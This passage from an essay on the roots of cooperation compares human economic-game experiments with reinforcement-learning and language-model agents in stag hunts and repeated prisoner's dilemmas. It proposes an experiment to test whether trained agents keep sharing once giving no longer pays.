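| 60% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3 |

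The richer environment tips the choice towards cooperation when 60 percent join, but makes no difference when 40 percent do. Starting from the poorer catch and 40 percent, it would take both a better catch and more willing partners to produce cooperation, so it makes little sense to divide that cooperation into a share from the environment and a share from the partners.

The contrast becomes sharper when hunters learn by switching to whichever option gets them more. With the richer catch, a group in which 60 percent hunt together at the start will end with everyone hunting together, while a group that starts at 40 percent will end with everyone hunting alone. The two groups will then have opposite habits in the same environment. To get the second group hunting together, a designer could raise the catch above 7.5 or add enough partners who always join the hunt.

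The laboratory evidence for the environment view comes from a setting where cooperation could succeed even if very few partners reciprocated. In Peysakhovich and Rand's cooperative condition, a game lasted eight rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players would earn 32 units each, while a constant defector would earn only 12 against tit-for-tat. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat would earn 7 and constant defection 8. Compared with constant defection, tit-for-tat therefore gains 20 units with a reciprocating partner and loses 1 with a defector, so it is the better choice if more than one partner in 21, or about 5 percent, reciprocates. The experiment is good evidence that a strongly rewarding environment can produce cooperation, but it provides little evidence about milder environments, where success depends more on how partners already behave.

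Across the societies studied, partners' behavior probably varied along with livelihood. Henrich and colleagues found that a purely selfish proposer should generally offer more in societies with higher payoffs to cooperation and more market integration, because responders there were more likely to reject low offers. The estimated effects are large but very imprecise, since the team could calculate the best selfish offer for only nine groups.

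A selfish hunter will join a hunt as soon as enough others do, so joining isn't a sacrifice. Some apparent generosity may similarly be confidence in other people. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants expected a trusted partner to return an average of 48 units after the cooperative condition and 33 after the uncooperative one. These expectations can't explain the larger gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice, so the experiment seems to have changed both what people expected and how much they were willing to give up.

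### Whether artificial learners respond as people do

The argument also assumes that an artificial agent will react to its environment roughly as a person would. Henrich and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They argue that people pick up local norms by imitation, without needing a reward, and come to value them for their own sake. A standard reinforcement learner has no such tendency unless a designer builds one in. It repeats whatever earned it rewards, and its neighbours can affect it only through those rewards, so the distinction between evoked and transmitted culture mostly disappears.

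In one public goods experiment that Henrich and colleagues describe, making players less anonymous led Chinese students, especially those from the mainland, to cooperate a great deal, but had no effect on Canadian students. If the same change affects people with different upbringings so differently, a designer should be cautious about predicting its effect on a neural network.

Language models are an intermediate case, because imitating human text may have taught them norms somewhat as a child learns them. Yet Piche and colleagues' models lost their cooperative habits when ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded greed. Comparing them with people isn't quite fair, because the models trained repeatedly in the setting that rewarded greed, while Peysakhovich and Rand's participants made each later choice once and received no feedback between games. With as much practice, people might have become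 selfish too.

The best reply to this doubt is that similar incentives can lead very different learners to similar behaviour. Wolves, whalers and software agents don't need the same psychology to learn that hunting together brings in more food. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* gives this reply some support. Its model assumes that people learn only how to play the first round of each new repeated prisoner's dilemma, and then react only to the previous round. On data it hadn't been fitted to, the model predicted human cooperation at least as well as both models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) starts with simulated learners instead. It works out which payoffs lead them to begin cooperating, then examines how far the same payoff boundary accounts for human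 play.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares people and learning algorithms in the same repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If both players defected, each earned 25 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. The researchers set the reward for mutual cooperation, $R$, at 32, 40 or 48 points, and varied the chance of another round, $\delta$, between 50 and 95 percent. For the algorithms, $\delta$ was the weight on the next round's payoff, which has the same effect on incentives. They tested 240 people and added data from earlier experiments. The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each move will eventually earn after each possible outcome of the last round.

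These games resemble the stag hunt. Suppose some partners cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, a strategy called grim trigger, while the rest always defect. With $R=40$ and $\delta=0.75$, a game lasts four rounds on average. Playing grim trigger with a like-minded partner earns $4\times40=160$ points, against $50+3\times25=125$ for defecting from the start. With a constant defector, it earns 13 points less than defecting would. So grim trigger pays if its share among partners is above

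$$\frac{13}{13+35}\approx0.27 .$$

The third column of the table shows the same calculation for other settings. The other figures are Kasberger and colleagues' results with their standard algorithm.

| Reward $R$ | Chance of another round | Share of cooperative partners needed | People cooperated | Algorithms cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50% | No share is enough | 8% | 0% |
| 32 | 75% | 81% | 19% | 0% |
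| 40 | 50% | 72% | 21% | 0% |
| 40 | 75% | 27% | 60% | Under 1% |

People cooperated more as the necessary share of cooperative partners fell. The algorithms hardly cooperated in any of these four settings, even where that share was fairly small. They began to cooperate when the rewards or the chance of another round rose further, but never in more than 60 percent of rounds, while people reached about 90 percent. In all twelve combinations, people cooperated more than the standard algorithm, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

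People and algorithms responded to incentives in the same general direction, but from different starting points. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate even when it is risky because they can infer one another's intentions and have been learning to cooperate all their lives. The algorithms began with no experience, though they could train for up to a billion rounds. Incentives strong enough to make people cooperate may therefore be too weak for an algorithm.

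Cooperation also depended on the details of the algorithm. When the researchers made the algorithm try random moves for much longer during training, it cooperated more than people did in the two settings with $\delta=0.95$ and the higher rewards, by 2 and 4 percentage points. In most of the less favourable settings, the extra exploration lowered cooperation or left it at zero.

People and algorithms also often sustained cooperation in different ways. People mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger, while the algorithms used tit-for-tat but almost never grim trigger. Some algorithms cooperated only after both players had defected, so a pair of them alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the payoffs the same but moved each algorithm among partners in a larger group, the alternating strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common, although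 people still cooperated more than the algorithms did. The arrangement of partners therefore affected what the algorithms learned, even in a study designed around payoffs.

Language models show a similar mixture of agreement and exceptions. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three fairly small models in tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Qwen3 and Phi-4 needed repeated play and competition between groups to keep cooperating. The third model, Cogito, cooperated more overall, especially with group competition alone. The researchers suspect that it understood the game less well. If so, we can infer little about its motives from its cooperation.

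All this supports the reply when cooperation is rewarded. If a designer makes the reward large enough, many kinds of learner will learn to cooperate. But the designer wants to know whether an agent will give something up when giving no longer benefits it. If cooperation were only a shared response to incentives, we would expect the agent to stop giving. The human evidence is useful because some people kept giving. No study described so far tests whether artificial agents do the same after a similar change of game.

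### An experiment that crosses the causes

An experiment could test this by changing three things separately: how much cooperation pays, how many environments an agent trains in, and whether its partners vary. Suppose two agents gather food on a map. In each round, an agent can carry a unit of food to its partner, which costs the giver 1 point and is worth $b$ points to the partner. If a gift raises the chance that the partner gives in the next round by $k$, then giving pays when

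$$bk>1 .$$

The researcher trains agents under every combination of the following conditions:

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to cooperation | $b=4$ | $b=1.25$ |
| Number of environments | One map | 10,000 maps with the same rules |
| Partners | Copies of the agent | A fixed pool with different habits |

The partners in the pool would gather food in different places and at different speeds, but all of them would respond to gifts with $k=0.5$. A gift then brings back 2 points on average when $b=4$ and about 0.6 when $b=1.25$, so giving leaves the agent better off only in the first case. The partners follow the same rules in both cases, so the payoff changes while their character doesn't. Copies of the agent can't be held fixed in this way because their behaviour changes as the agent learns, so a researcher using them would have to record how much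 they gave.

Besides these eight combinations, two further conditions would address questions left by the human studies. In one, partners give three-quarters of the time whatever the agent does, so the agent is treated well but has no incentive to give. That would separate the effect of being treated well from the effect of being rewarded for giving, which Peysakhovich and Rand's design couldn't do. In the other, the agent always has the same reciprocating partner. Evidence from fishing crews and settled camps suggests that a steady group may matter more than a variety of partners.

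For a fair comparison, the researcher should train every group until it can deliver food equally well, rather than for the same number of steps. When Jha and colleagues combined their varied kitchens with partly random partners, the agents averaged 28 points with unfamiliar partners in the five classic kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained on varied kitchens alone. After the same training time, the first group had also reached only about half the training reward of the second. In the food game, an agent that hadn't yet learned to find its partner would seem selfish, so the researcher should also report delivery skill separately from willingness to give.

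The final test would take place in a new game with different objects and an unfamiliar partner. For example, the agent might have water that a stranger needs. The agent loses points by handing it over, the stranger can't return the favour, and they never meet again. The agent should also be able to leave the water where nobody can use it. If it does that just as often, it has a habit of putting things down rather than sharing. After measuring the agent's first choices, the researcher would let it keep learning in the new game and record how long any sharing lasted. A disposition to share should persist after the first few times the agent loses points by giving.

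Each position predicts a different pattern:

| What matters most | Which agents should share most with the stranger |
|---|---|
| Environment structure | Those trained where giving paid, on one map or many |
| Environment variety | Those trained on many maps, even with copies as partners |
| Partner variety | Those trained with the pool, even on one map |
| Both kinds of variety together | Those trained on many maps with the pool, by more than the two separate gains combined |
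| What the agent starts with | Little difference between conditions, but large differences between algorithms or starting models |

Jha and colleagues could fairly object that they claim only to teach cooperative skill, so a failure to share wouldn't count against their method. But their view predicts that agents trained on many maps will find and help an unfamiliar partner more easily when both benefit. The researcher should test that too.

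The interaction between the payoff and the number of maps might be the most revealing result. If variety itself makes agents cooperative, training on 10,000 maps should increase sharing even when the rewards didn't favor giving. If variety only helps agents generalize the behavior that was rewarded, it should increase sharing after training with $b=4$ and reduce it after training with $b=1.25$. The second pattern seems more likely given the evidence so far, but nobody has run this comparison.

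Researchers should repeat Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment with language models, since the models start with habits worth measuring. Testing a copy of each model before the experiment's training would supply the baseline the original study lacked, and show whether an environment that rewards cooperation makes a model more generous or only preserves the generosity it had. The moves should also have neutral names, as they did in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

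Agents trained from scratch might well stop sharing in every condition as soon as they learned that it didn't increase their reward. In that case, varied maps, varied partners and a setting that rewarded giving would all have failed to give them a disposition to share. Designers would then have reason to try building in tendencies that people bring to these games, such as imitating others and valuing a norm for its own sake.
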